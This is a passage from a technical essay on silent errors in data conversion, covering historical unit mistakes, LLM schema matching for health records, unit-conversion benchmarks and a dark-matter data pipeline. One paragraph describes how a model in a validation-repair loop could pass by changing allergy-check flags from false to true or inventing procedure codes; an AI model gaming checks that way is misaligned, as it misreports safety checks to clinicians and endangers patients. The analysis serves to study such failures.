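| Mars Climate Orbiter | No conversion | Interface specification | Talks between two teams after the loss |
| Laufenburg bridge | Conversion with the wrong sign | The two countries' height systems | Bridge parts at different heights |
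| VA record system | Misrouting | Links between orders and locations in the software | Patients asking about missing scans |
| Gene names | Automatic change of data type | Researchers' knowledge of the column | Scans of published files |
| PYUSD | Scale applied twice, probably | The token's software | Staff seeing the amount |

In all five cases, somebody had the missing context or could have looked it up, so a checker would not have had to guess from an ambiguous value alone. The navigators had a specification, and the VA's software had information on which locations would work. The people or programs with this information didn't use it when the data crossed from one system to the other.

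No single check would have caught all five failures. A unit label in the orbiter's file would have revealed the missing conversion, but it would not have helped at Laufenburg, where both heights were in metres. A size limit would have stopped the PYUSD error, but no reasonable limit on the height of a riverbank would have caught a difference of 54 cm. An inspector could have read every field of a VA order without finding a wrong medical instruction, because the failure was in delivery. Only the service that was supposed to act on the order could confirm that it had arrived.

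The size of an error is also a poor guide to the harm it does. The largest error, a factor of a million, cost users nothing because Paxos still controlled the tokens and could destroy them. The orbiter's much smaller error accumulated for months, and then nobody could undo it.

### What carries over to language models

A language model can read "Degrees Celsius" in a tool's description and still send a Fahrenheit value, just as Lockheed Martin's software could write pound-force seconds despite the orbiter's specification. In both cases, someone has to write a test that checks the unit. Engineers also spent four months on the file's format. A guarantee that output fits a schema, which some language models now have, would have saved them some of that work and let them find the unit error sooner, but it would not have corrected the unit.

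The VA case is the most relevant to agents, because they often judge whether a request worked by the reply they get. Clinicians received a message that their orders had gone through, and an agent would have received the same message. The agent could learn more by querying the destination system for the new appointment. Wrong amounts have already occurred in systems where models wrote code or moved money, including the crypto lender Moonwell and the agent Lobstar Wilde.

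Testing is less reliable for direct conversion by a language model than it was for older software. The orbiter's ground software made the same mistake with every firing, so one test with a known answer would have exposed it. One test can also expose an error in a generated adapter, provided that it runs the faulty part of the code. In direct conversion, the model may handle the same record correctly on one run and incorrectly on another. If it leaves one record in a hundred unconverted, at random, a test of 100 records will find no errors 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A tester would need 299 records to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

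Whether occasional errors do less harm than constant ones depends on how the receiving system uses the data. If the orbiter's software had left only one firing in a hundred unconverted, and all firings were equal, it would have underestimated their total effect by less than 1% instead of 78%, and the spacecraft might well have survived. A lost hospital order, by contrast, harms a patient however many others arrive, and a rare loss is less likely to make anyone suspect the software.

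It is also harder to prevent a model's errors by avoiding known triggers. The gene-naming committee could rename 27 genes because it knew which symbols Excel would convert. A model's mistakes can depend on the surrounding text and may change when the provider replaces the model, so nobody can list every input to avoid. Spreadsheets have a milder form of this problem, as the Finnish dates and the change in Google Sheets show.

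A constant error is also easier to repair. Once NASA's engineers knew the factor, they could correct every firing in the file and recalculate the whole trajectory. If a model has made scattered mistakes, applying one factor to all the data would spoil the records that were right, so somebody has to compare each record with its source. This is possible only if the source still exists, so a system that uses direct conversion should keep the original value and its unit beside the converted one.

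## Matching fields between two schemas

Before an adapter can convert anything, somebody has to decide which field in one system corresponds to which field in the other. Database researchers call this schema matching. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *LLMATCH* that matching a single pair of schemas can take two experts up to 500 hours, so a language model that can read field names and documentation in seconds is attractive. But the adapter repeats a wrong match in every record, like the orbiter's unit error. A wrong match also tends to pass validation, since a date is valid in any date field.

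### How a wrong match gets in

A matching program starts by describing each field to the model. Many programs give only the column's name and description, sometimes with a sentence about its table. In Chen and colleagues' example, the source column is `CHARTTIME`, from the intensive care database MIMIC-III, and the target schema has both `observation_time` and `recorded_time`. The description of `CHARTTIME`, "records the time at which an observation was made", suggests `observation_time`, but the word "records" also resembles `recorded_time`. A program that describes one column at a time leaves out the neighbouring column `STORETIME`, which holds the time of data entry and so shows that `CHARTTIME` matches `observation_time`.

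Sample values would not help here, because both columns contain ordinary timestamps. In *Towards Scalable Schema Mapping using Large Language Models* (2025), Buss, Safari and colleagues found that written descriptions improved matching more than any other information they tested, while sample values slightly reduced accuracy with a single prompt. They also warn that reordering a table's columns can change a model's answer.

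Large schemas have too many fields to compare at once, so the program next makes a shortlist. It usually compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and keeps the 20 or so target fields closest to the source field. If the right field is worded differently from the source field, it may be left off the shortlist, and the model then has only wrong fields to choose from.

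In *Constraint-Guided Enterprise Data Mapping with Large Language Models*, Monka, Anantharam and colleagues (2026) built a test around this weakness. At Bosch, where they work, a supplier may list a Fiat Panda's engine as 1000 cc while the company's catalogue lists it as 1.0 L. In their synthetic catalogue, the right entry has unfamiliar wording, while the wrong entries include near-copies of the source text with one decisive detail changed. On a hard version of the test, the first 50 candidates from Magneto, a leading matching program, included the right entry only 17% of the time. The test deliberately concentrates difficult cases and matches whole records rather than columns, but a shortlist of columns based on similar wording can fail in the same way.

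The model then chooses a match from the shortlist, often with no option to reject every candidate. Chen and colleagues require one target for every source column. In *Enabling interoperability across disparate health data sources using Large Language Models*, Ozonze, Okonor and colleagues (2026) told three chatbots that each target field "must be matched to one source element". These rules do little harm in a test where every field has a counterpart, but in a real migration some fields have none, and the model has to give each of those a wrong match.

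Conflicts arise when two source columns match the same target. If the program allows both matches, one column's values may overwrite the other's. Requiring one-to-one matches can make an earlier mistake worse. For example, if the model has wrongly matched `STORETIME` to `observation_time`, only `recorded_time` is left for `CHARTTIME`, so the two columns are swapped. Sometimes the target has too few columns. *Bridging openEHR and OMOP* (2026) examines mappings from openEHR, a standard for clinical records, to the OMOP common data model, a standard database layout for medical research. The paper distinguishes the time of an event from the time of its wider context, but mappings can send both to one OMOP column.

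With more than two tables, matches also form chains. *SINT-Flow* (Korini and Bizer, 2026) describes a program that groups columns if they match directly or through another column. If `zipcode` in one table matches `code` in a second, and `code` matches `zip` in a third, all three become a single column. If `code` is really a venue's reference number and also matches the reference numbers in five other tables, even one false match between `code` and a postcode column would mix postcodes and reference numbers from every table in the group.

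Finally, the program turns the list of matches into rules for moving data, and it can go wrong here even if every match is right. Buss and colleagues give an example with a source that has one table of medicines and one of clinical trials, linked by a medicine's ID, *i*. Leaving out dates and the translation of drug names, the correct rule is

Meds(*i*, *g*) ∧ Trial(*i*, *f*) → ∃*x* [Drugs(*x*, *g*) ∧ ClinicalTrials(*x*, *f*)]

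This means that when a medicine named *g* has a trial with details *f*, the target must contain both under a shared new ID, *x*. A program that handles each table separately would produce two rules:

Meds(*i*, *g*) → ∃*x* Drugs(*x*, *g*)

Trial(*i*, *f*) → ∃*x* ClinicalTrials(*x*, *f*)

The *x* in one rule is unrelated to the *x* in the other, so the target would contain the right drugs and trials but nothing to connect a trial with the drug it tested.

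The rules also need formulas for converting values. Monka and colleagues report that their model reliably picked the right fields for a rule, but its formulas were unreliable. Some left out a necessary conversion, and others fitted the examples so closely that they corrupted other values.

### What swapped times would do to a clinical study

Suppose a nurse finds at 08:00 that a patient's blood pressure is low, at 08:20 gives a drug to raise it, and at 09:00 types the reading into the computer. If the columns for measurement time and entry time are swapped, the low reading appears to come 40 minutes after the drug, and a researcher would count it as evidence that the drug did not work.

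Staff normally enter a reading after taking it, so the swap shifts readings in one direction only, and adding more patients would not average out this error. Subtracting a typical delay would not fix it either, because the delay probably depends on how busy the ward is, which may depend on how ill the patients are. Every timestamp would still be valid and plausible, usually with the correct date.

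Once somebody notices the swap, it is easy to undo if the adapter copied both columns. If it copied only `STORETIME`, the true observation times exist only in the source.

### What F1 hides

Most matching studies report F1, which combines precision (the share of proposed matches that are right) and recall (the share of true matches that the program found).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

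Suppose two schemas have 20 true matches. One program proposes 18 matches, all of them right, and leaves two target columns empty. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.9, so its F1 is about 0.947. A second program proposes 20 matches, of which 19 are right, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.95. The second program scores slightly higher, but its one wrong match fills a column with the wrong data, which means a million wrong values in a table with a million rows. Anyone who opens the first program's output, by contrast, can see the two empty columns.

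F1 also weights every field equally, so confusing two patient identifiers lowers the score by the same amount as confusing two comment fields. It counts only matches between fields, so the mapping that lost the link between drugs and trials would score a perfect 1.

Buss and colleagues generally put recall ahead of precision, because a person can reject a wrong suggestion more easily than find a missing match. Wang and colleagues take the same view of most industrial uses. This makes sense if somebody reviews the suggestions, and Buss and colleagues expect users to do so, since a schema seldom contains all of an organisation's rules. If the matches go into an adapter without review, a missing match is usually safer than a wrong one.

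### Why results range from perfect to poor

Models can match small schemas as well as people do. In *Automatic End-to-End Data Integration using Large Language Models* (2026), Steiner and Bizer had GPT-5.2 match nine tables about video games, companies and music to three target schemas. The tables had 5 to 10 columns each, and the schemas had 8 to 12 fields. The model received column names, sample rows and descriptions of the target fields, and it could answer that a column had no match. It found all 67 correct matches with no false ones, as did the graduate students who served as data engineers. Two of the tables had headings such as `Attribute_1`, so the model had to work from the values alone. It distinguished companies' assets from their revenue by the size of the numbers. A conventional program that compares column names averaged an F1 of 0.32. The matching cost six cents in total.

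Steiner and Bizer acknowledge the limits of this result. Each source was a single flat table, and each column had at most one counterpart. The data was public, so GPT-5.2 may have been trained on it. Values could also be wrong even when the columns were matched correctly. For example, the conversion code treated an album length of 2000 as minutes, although it was probably in seconds.

The same model, GPT-5.2, did less well on a harder task from the same university. Korini and Bizer used 93 tables, many of which mixed different kinds of things, such as events and their venues. The model had no documentation and had to design the shared schema as well as match columns to it. Its F1 for the matches was 0.84, even after a second look at doubtful ones.

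Health databases have produced much lower scores. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on pairs of single tables with 13 to 20 columns and got F1 scores from 0.83 to 0.97. On two banks' schemas, with 27 and 36 columns, it scored 0.85. When the target was OMOP, with 432 columns in 39 tables, it scored between 0.30 and 0.37 on five health databases. Newer models would probably do better, but the same model produced both the high and the low scores. Part of the drop may come from the method, which lets a column match several targets and accepts more false matches to miss fewer true ones.

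Size, documentation and subject all differ at once in that comparison, so it cannot show which matters most. Chen and colleagues come closer to isolating the role of context. They matched questions from earlier rounds of two long-running American surveys, one on retirement and one on household income, to questions from later rounds. The test consisted of 415 decisions, all involving questions with a near-identical twin elsewhere in the same questionnaire. GPT-5.4 (the March 2026 version) chose correctly 51.6% of the time from names and descriptions alone, and 84.3% of the time with every field from both questionnaires in the prompt. Accuracy rose to 95.4% with their program, ConStruM, which instead gives the model summaries of the surrounding sections and short notes on how similar questions differ.

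The full questionnaires contained everything the model needed, so the gap between 84.3% and 95.4% suggests that a model can miss the deciding fact in a long prompt. In a further test with the same candidates and instructions, the model also did better with selected context, getting 96.1% right compared with 83.4% with all the fields. Selecting context doesn't make a weaker model reliable, though. On the retirement survey, GPT-5.4-mini improved only from 40.9% to 48.8%, using context it had prepared itself.

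Extra context made almost no difference when Chen and colleagues matched MIMIC-III to OMOP, although their `CHARTTIME` example comes from MIMIC-III. Adding context with ConStruM to an existing matching method that used GPT-4.1, an older model, raised the number of correct matches from 95 to 96 out of 155. Chen and colleagues suggest that the existing method already used most of the helpful context. If so, the remaining errors have other causes, and a likely one is OMOP's own conventions, which a reader of MIMIC-III's documentation would not know.

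A larger model may still confuse similar entries. Monka and colleagues tried three sizes of GPT-5.4 on their synthetic catalogue, and all three mostly chose entries with the wrong engine size, unit or identifier. GPT-5.4-mini scored an F1 of at most 0.32, which rose to 0.66 when fixed rules removed impossible candidates first. But on a public set of column-matching tasks, their ranking method put a right answer first for every column. They call this the easy case because the columns differ clearly in wording and meaning. High scores on public benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of how well a method will work on a company's own data.

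In *LLM-Driven Approach to Modeling Tool Interoperability in Automotive Domain*, Petrovic, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 122B convert a description of a car's sensors and actuators within and between two modelling languages, Ecore and SysML v2. Both models preserved the meaning of every element in every scenario, and none of their errors were silent. Their Ecore output always passed the validation script, but their SysML v2 output passed in only 40% to 80% of attempts, mainly because they misused the language's notation. A validator catches such mistakes, and the program can then prompt the model to try again.

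The car description had five components and 16 values, and the names barely changed in the published example, where `range` stayed the same and `fieldOfView` became `fov`. With so few fields, hardly any could be mistaken for another, but the strict notation gave the models many chances to make a visible error. In most conversions to JSON, visible errors are less likely because the notation is simple, and confusing one field with another is more likely because a large schema has many similar fields.

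### Health records

Hospitals have to match their fields to shared standards before they can exchange or pool records. The main standard besides OMOP is FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), which divides a record into "resources" such as Patient, Encounter and Procedure. Models usually find the right part of a record but choose the wrong field within it.

| Source field | Right FHIR field | Wrong FHIR field | Effect |
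|---|---|---|---|
| `intime` | `Encounter.location.period.start` | `Encounter.location.period.end` | Arrival on a ward becomes departure |
| `procedure_date` | `Procedure.performedDateTime` | `Procedure.performedPeriod.high` | The date becomes the end of a period with no start |
| `provider_id` | `Procedure.performer.actor.identifier` | `Procedure.identifier` | A clinician's ID becomes the procedure's ID |

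The first row comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models for Standardizing Clinical Data Using Health Level Seven* (2026), by Riquelme-Tornel, Costa del Amo and Martínez-Costa, and the others come from Ozonze and colleagues. Each of the three wrong fields accepts the same type of value as the right one. The last error could do the most damage, because two operations by the same surgeon would have the same ID, and a receiving system might treat them as one.

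Riquelme-Tornel and colleagues matched 65 fields from MIMIC-IV to FHIR. With good documentation, the right resource was always among the two candidates the model received. GPT-4o still matched only 80.6% of the fields correctly and Llama 3.3 70B 69.5%, each with its best prompt. GPT-4o made about 12.6 errors per run, typically choosing the right resource but the wrong final field in 11.8 of them. The scoring was generous, since the models could suggest three fields and needed only one to be right. The study appeared in November 2026, but both models are old.

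Fuller documentation improved matching. In a version of the test without table descriptions, GPT-4o matched 64.4% of fields when given the database's original column descriptions and 76.5% when given fuller ones that a language model had written. A hospital could therefore improve its matching considerably by improving its documentation first, but someone should check the new descriptions. If a model wrongly describes `CHARTTIME` as the time of data entry, every later match will be based on that error.

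Ozonze and colleagues used ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek between January and April 2025 to match four research data models to FHIR from field names alone. They counted 314 errors in 2,583 matches, or about 12%. Observations, which include laboratory results and vital signs, accounted for 44% of the errors. The chatbots' matches also varied between runs. On Sentinel, one of the four data models, ChatGPT found the right match for 90% of fields in at least one of three runs, but for only 23% in all three. A hospital that ran the prompt once would get a complete table of matches with no reliable sign of which ones would change on a second run.

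Even in the right field, a value may be a local code that the receiving system has no definition for. Hospitals must then map it to a controlled vocabulary such as SNOMED CT, a large catalogue of clinical terms. *Kineret* describes how Israel's largest hospital network moved its records to OMOP. The network's hospitals used a national extension of the diagnosis codes, had added codes of their own, and wrote some descriptions in Hebrew. A language-based model mapped about 85% of the terms with an accuracy above 0.9, and specialists such as pharmacists and laboratory staff mapped the rest by hand.

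*Development and Evaluation of SNOMED CT Automated Mapping Tool* reports that a tool's top five suggestions included the right code for 92.6% of diagnoses and 93.6% of surgical procedures. The tool cut the time for mapping and writing new terms by about three quarters, though staff still mapped 70% of cases manually. The top-five figures overstate how well the tool would work unattended, because an adapter has to take the first suggestion without a person to pick the right one.

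A FHIR validator does little to catch wrong codes. In *Development of a FHIR-based Korean IPS Data Pipeline and User-Centered UI Design*, a FHIR server found no format errors in a record that a model had written, apart from expected errors about missing references. People still had to replace the Korean billing code for a procedure with the SNOMED CT code from an official table.

*Schema-Grounded LLM Extraction for FHIR Patient Digital Twins* (2026) counts schema violations and other errors in a program that turns clinical notes into FHIR records. In 20 hand-checked notes, the program missed 17 items, gave 12 codes at the wrong level of detail, recorded 8 wrong relations and invented 2 items. The other 3 of the 42 errors violated the schema. Twenty notes are too few to give a precise error rate, but schema validation alone would have missed most of these errors.

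Asking a model to repair output that a validator rejects can turn a visible error into a silent one. Shen (2026), in *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability*, tested such a loop with three small open models, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma2 9B, on 320 invented clinical cases. The share of outputs that fitted the schema rose from 89% to 99%. Many repairs were harmless, such as changing "BD" to "BID", both of which mean "twice daily". But Shen did not evaluate whether the outputs were clinically correct. The validator checked only a code's format, not whether the code existed, so a model whose procedure code was rejected could pass by returning any five digits.

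The schema also had flags to show that somebody had checked the patient's allergies and possible drug interactions, but it accepted only `true`. If a model returned `false`, the validator reported an error and the program prompted the model to correct it. The prompt included an instruction to preserve clinical accuracy, but the model could pass validation by changing `false` to `true`, whether or not anyone had done the checks.

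## Converting units, scales, dates and codes

A value can reach the right field and still be wrong, because the source and target fields may use different units, date systems or code lists. To convert the value, a model or its code has to identify both conventions, choose the right conversion rule, and apply it exactly once. A mistake at any of these steps can still produce a valid value.

| Step that fails | Value to convert | Right result | Wrong result | Mistake |
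|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the source convention | 42615, a date from an Excel file that counts days from 1904 | 3 September 2020 | 2 September 2016 | Counting from 1900, as most Excel files do |
| Recognising the target convention | 100 litres, for a British system that uses imperial gallons | 22.0 | 26.4 | Converting to US gallons |
| Choosing the rule | A temperature rise of 10 °C, in Fahrenheit | 18 | 50 | Adding 32, as for a thermometer reading |
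| Applying the rule once | China, which is CH in an old US government code list, in international (ISO) codes | CN | KM | Converting twice |

In the last row, the old American list uses CN for the Comoros, so a second pass through the same conversion table changes China's code to KM, the ISO code for the Comoros. If the adapter skips the conversion, the record keeps CH, the ISO code for Switzerland. A range limit can catch some wrong numbers, but it doesn't help with codes.

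### When the factor depends on the substance

American laboratories report cholesterol in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), while British ones use millimoles per litre (mmol/L). The American unit measures mass and the British one counts molecules, so the conversion depends on how heavy the molecule is. A mole of cholesterol weighs about 386.7 grams and a mole of glucose about 180.2 grams. A result of 200 mg/dL is 2,000 milligrams per litre, which gives

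cholesterol: 2,000 / 386.7 ≈ 5.2 mmol/L

glucose: 2,000 / 180.2 ≈ 11.1 mmol/L

If an adapter applies the glucose conversion factor to a cholesterol result of 200 mg/dL, it reports 11.1 mmol/L. That value is schema-valid, and doctors do see such values in people with inherited high cholesterol. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. A glucose level of 200 mg/dL is the threshold for diagnosing diabetes in patients with symptoms, but the cholesterol factor converts it to 5.2 mmol/L, a normal glucose result.

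The units are correct in both cases, so a check of units alone would accept either number. The correct conversion depends on the substance, which laboratory records usually name in a separate field. Suppose a model sees one sample record, a glucose test, and writes an adapter that divides every value by 18.02. The adapter will pass tests on any number of glucose records, then silently give a wrong value for the first cholesterol result.

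### Hectares to acres

Falcão and colleagues tested a conversion in which both units were explicit. They collected the boundaries of 222 real farm fields and wrote them in a format based on that of John Deere, the tractor maker. Working from one example of the target format, models had to convert these records to GeoJSON, a standard format for map shapes. The first version of the task required only the boundary, the second added an ID, and the third added the area in hectares. In the fourth, the input still gave the area in hectares, labelled "ha", but the target field was `area_acres`.

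In June 2025 they chose 13 open models, each supposed to have at most 70 billion parameters, from a leaderboard for writing code. They dropped one after noticing that it had 141 billion. Another took nearly 20 minutes per direct conversion and had failed all 58 it attempted, so they tested it only on writing adapters. They ran each remaining combination three times, making nearly 64,000 calls in total. The table gives the average pass@1 of three of the stronger models, all of which now have much newer successors.

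| Model | Method | Boundary only | With ID | With hectares | With acres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Direct | 0.997 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Generated adapter | 0.895 | 0.913 | 0.931 | 0.752 |
| Llama 3 70B | Direct | 0.054 | 0.135 | 0.847 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | Generated adapter | 0.902 | 0.931 | 0.896 | 0.012 |
| Codestral 22B | Direct | 0.003 | 0.521 | 0.781 | 0 |
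| Codestral 22B | Generated adapter | 0.622 | 0.623 | 0.659 | 0.288 |

Several models did better at direct conversion as the task grew. Falcão and colleagues think this is because those models tended to copy extra properties from the input. Copying an ID or an area counted as a failure unless the target had a place for it.

Direct conversion to acres failed every time, for every model, but the scoring was very strict. When Falcão and colleagues first ran the acres version, many outputs differed from the expected answer only in the last decimal places. They traced this to lost precision in their own answer key, rebuilt the key and ran the test again, and direct conversion still scored zero. The areas have around 16 decimal places, and a model that writes out a product digit by digit has to get all of them right. An answer correct to the nearest square metre scores the same as one with the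 wrong factor, and the published counts don't separate the two. The zero therefore shows that these models could not do long multiplication exactly, but it is weak evidence that they chose the wrong conversion rule.

Generated adapters have an advantage here because Python does the multiplication. But an adapter that multiplies by 2.471 instead of 2.4710538 fails an exact match, although the difference is only about a fifth of a square metre per hectare. That could explain much of Llama 3's fall from 0.896 to 0.012, since a model that has learned to write 2.471 would fail on almost every field.

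A real conversion error can be just as hard to see. The paper's printed example pairs 0.0922 hectares with 0.2479 acres, which is about 9% higher than the correct figure of 0.228. The answer key as a whole probably doesn't have this error, because three quarters of the best model's adapters matched it.

Falcão and colleagues also counted how the conversions failed. Their counts combine all models and all four versions of the task.

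| Type of failure | Direct (24,339 failures) | Generated adapter (22,472 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Output differs from the expected data | 37.2% | 34.9% |
| Invalid JSON | 36.4% | 0.1% |
| Error when calling the model | 26.1% | 35.4% |
| Code crashes or doesn't compile | – | 28.6% |
| Other | 0.2% | 1.0% |

Only the failures in the first row, a minority, could go unnoticed. The best model, Qwen2.5-Coder, had a different pattern. Its adapters failed in 12.7% of conversions, and 92% of those failures were well-formed output that differed from the expected data. Some of these would be harmless rounding differences. Still, a company that switched from a weak model to this one would see far fewer failures, and nearly all the remaining ones would produce no error message.

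### Right fields, wrong values

Larsen and Moghaddam used a tolerance of 0.01 so that answers would not fail over the last decimal places. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-nano, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with and without reasoning, in which the model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Every model scored at least 0.98 for producing the right fields, so the differences between models came from the values in those fields. Average pass@1 was 0.77 with direct conversion and 0.83 with generated adapters, but the gap varied greatly among the ten scenarios.

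| Scenario | Direct | Generated adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Dates as text to Unix seconds | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| Weather record to a new version | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Sensor readings, Celsius to Fahrenheit | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Measurement names to the OpenTelemetry standard | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| All types of mismatch combined | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Combining several sensors | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Four scenarios on naming, nesting, missing fields and lists | 1.00 | 1.00 |

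Code helps with dates because an adapter can call Python's date library, whereas in direct conversion the model has to count the seconds since 1970 itself, including leap years. Converting 18.5 °C needs only one short multiplication and an addition, which most models can do without code. An adapter also doesn't help if the model misreads the unit or misunderstands what the target field should contain, because the model writes the same mistake into the code. The sensor scores fit this explanation, but they don't show that adapters were worse. With six models and three runs each, the scores of 0.56 for direct conversion and 0.50 for adapters are ten and nine successes out of 18.

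The software also runs each new adapter on a sample record before storing it. Larsen and Moghaddam credit this test with catching errors that would pass silently in direct conversion. The test can catch code that crashes, but it does not catch a wrong conversion factor, because the sample has no known right answer to check the output against.

### The overthinking explanation

GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Grok failed the sensor scenario in every run, while GPT-4o and the non-reasoning Grok converted the readings directly without a mistake. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest that reasoning models overthink simple tasks, and that errors accumulate over a long chain of inference even when the formula is as short as the Fahrenheit conversion.

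Other results make this doubtful. Both models that failed on the sensor readings got the combined scenario right in every run, although it includes every type of mismatch in the test. On measurement names, which need no formula, the reasoning Grok was right every time, while GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano always failed and GPT-5.2 succeeded in at most one run out of three. In that scenario, OpenAI's GPT-5 family did worse than the other models, regardless of which models reasoned.

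Slips in a long calculation should also vary from run to run. If a model fails one scenario every time and passes a harder one every time, the more likely cause is that its answers and the answer key follow different interpretations of the task. Larsen and Moghaddam wrote the reference answers by hand and acknowledge that they may contain mistakes. A mismatch in interpretation could arise with OpenTelemetry, a standard for data about running software, which expresses utilisation as a fraction between 0 and 1. If the source gives a processor's utilisation as 72%, a model that follows the standard would return 0.72. An answer key that only renames the field would contain 72, so the better answer would count as wrong.

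Three runs is also a very small sample. A model that succeeds 63% of the time will fail all three runs about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), so a score of zero doesn't rule out a fairly capable model. Reading the rejected outputs would be the quickest way to find out whether the models miscalculated or read an ambiguous record in another reasonable way.

### Safeguards that start too late

Larsen and Moghaddam's software applies three safeguards in a fixed order. It first validates the output against the target schema and checks the format of the model's response and the model's reported confidence. If these checks pass, the output goes straight to the receiving system. Otherwise, the software asks the model for three new mappings and takes a majority vote. If the vote also fails, it uses a set of fixed rules.

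Unless the model reports low confidence, a Celsius figure in a Fahrenheit field passes the first safeguard, and neither the vote nor the fixed rules run. The fixed rules include the correct formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, so running it on every record with known units and comparing the results with the model's output would have exposed the error with almost no extra computation.

The vote would probably not have helped even if it had run. It decides which source field matches which target field, and the models already got nearly all of those matches right. In the tests, the safeguards raised GPT-5.2's sensor score by 0.33 with direct conversion and lowered GPT-5's by 0.33 with generated adapters. Each combination had only three runs, so each change amounts to one run. Larsen and Moghaddam describe the safeguards as a safety net and say that they do little for accuracy. That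 description fits outputs that break the schema, but a unit error in schema-valid output does not trigger the safeguards.

### Square roots taken twice or not at all

A conversion also goes wrong if two parts of a system both perform it, or if each leaves it to the other. Yuan and Ramanathan (2026), in *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository*, ran into this problem while automating updates to AxionLimits, a public collection of more than 600 experimental limits on dark matter. Each limit bounds how strongly a hypothetical particle can interact with ordinary matter, a quantity called its coupling, *g*. Papers usually publish a limit as a curve, but one paper may plot *g*, another *g*², and a third a decay rate or a lifetime. One volunteer does most of the converting so that physicists can compare the curves.

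In an early version of the automated system, both the model that read the graph and the code that then processed the values could convert them. For one paper that plotted the square of a coupling, sometimes both took the square root and sometimes neither did. Yuan and Ramanathan report that this turned correct readings into errors of about eight orders of magnitude.

If the true coupling is 10⁻⁸, the graph shows its square, 10⁻¹⁶. Leaving out the square root keeps 10⁻¹⁶, which is eight orders of magnitude too small, while taking it twice gives 10⁻⁴, which is four orders too large. Nothing in the number shows whether someone has already converted it, and the same problem probably led to Paxos's 300 trillion tokens.

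Yuan and Ramanathan's remedy was to do all conversions in a single registry of reviewed formulas. The model now copies values exactly as the graph shows them and records which quantity they represent. If it records the standard quantity but a separate reading of the axis label contradicts this, the system uses the label. The registry then converts the values, unless the model has marked them as already converted. On the paper with the squared coupling, the typical error fell to about 10%.

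Like the laboratory factors, some formulas in the registry depend on more than the unit. For example, the code converts one measure of a fifth force by multiplying its square root by 500 if the particle couples to photons and by 4,000 if it couples to electrons. Another formula uses the particle's mass, so the factor changes from point to point along the curve.

The model still sometimes converts values without reporting it, so each formula also checks that its input has a plausible size. Squaring a very small number makes it much smaller, so if a curve is labeled *g*² but its values are in the usual range for *g*, the code treats the label as wrong and doesn't take the root. In one case, this check kept a reading within about 15% of the reference, when it would otherwise have been wrong by a factor of a million. The method works because the two ranges hardly overlap, so it would do little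 for Celsius and Fahrenheit, whose usual ranges do.

If the registry has no formula for a quantity, a person has to look at the paper. This happened for 20 of the 329 papers in the evaluation. An earlier version failed to flag some of these cases because it looked for familiar symbols in the model's description. For example, it would find *g*ₚ in the product *g*ₛ*g*ₚ and apply a formula meant for *g*ₚ alone. Yuan and Ramanathan also tried combining three readings of each graph, using Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 papers. This improved accuracy by less than 1% at three times the cost.

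Even with the registry, the fixed pipeline did much worse than an agent that chose its own method. The agent received the paper, a list of standard quantities and units, and tools for reading files and running code. An extraction counted as a success if its mass range overlapped the reference's by more than 90% in both directions and if at least 90% of the compared points agreed within a factor of two.

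| Model | Agent | Fixed pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 52.6% | 20.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 16.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.6% | 3.4% |

Much of the agent's advantage came from reading graphs better rather than converting units. For one narrow curve, the pipeline returned a few approximate values from the text, while the agent traced the curve. But the agent was also better at some conversions. In a paper on particle decay, the pipeline quoted the right equation but left the values unconverted, and the agent did the calculation. The pipeline could not resolve the conventions in nine papers well enough for scoring, while the agent had no such failures.

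This comparison doesn't show that a conversion registry is a bad idea, because the two methods differed in almost everything else. An agent that chose its own way of reading a graph and then used reviewed formulas might do better than either method. The agent's conversions also varied between runs. When Fable 5 processed the same papers twice, most results barely changed, but for 7 of 92 papers the typical error differed by about a quarter or more. The two largest changes came from different choices of physical scenario and rescaling.

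The evaluation also misses some errors in the registry's conversion factors, because the scoring program uses the registry to convert both the extracted curve and the reference curve. A wrong factor that applies to both cancels out, and the comparison still shows perfect agreement. Yuan and Ramanathan acknowledge this and check the factors separately against the physics literature. Their system sends every proposed update to a person, and none has entered the public collection so far.

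### A missing multiplication at Moonwell

Moonwell is a lending service that runs on blockchains. Customers borrow against tokens they have deposited, and a program called an oracle supplies the price of each token. If the deposit's value falls too low, anyone may repay part of the loan and take some of the deposit in exchange, at the oracle's price. One of the tokens is cbETH, issued by the company Coinbase, which in February 2026 was worth about 1.12 units of the cryptocurrency ether (ETH). Its price in dollars takes one multiplication:

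1.12 ETH per cbETH × about $1,960 per ETH ≈ $2,200 per cbETH

On February 15, Moonwell switched to a new oracle setup. According to the project's post-mortem, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, the oracle "used only the raw cbETH/ETH exchange rate" and so reported cbETH's price as about $1.12. Automated traders could then repay roughly a dollar of debt and receive a cbETH token worth $2,200, and they took 1,096 tokens this way. A few other users borrowed cbETH at the false price against very little collateral. Moonwell was left with $1.78 million in loans that nobody would repay.

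The company managing Moonwell's risk noticed the error within four minutes and cut the limit on new borrowing almost to zero, as Rekt's *Moonwell* recounts. But existing loans remained exposed because correcting the oracle required five days of voting and waiting.

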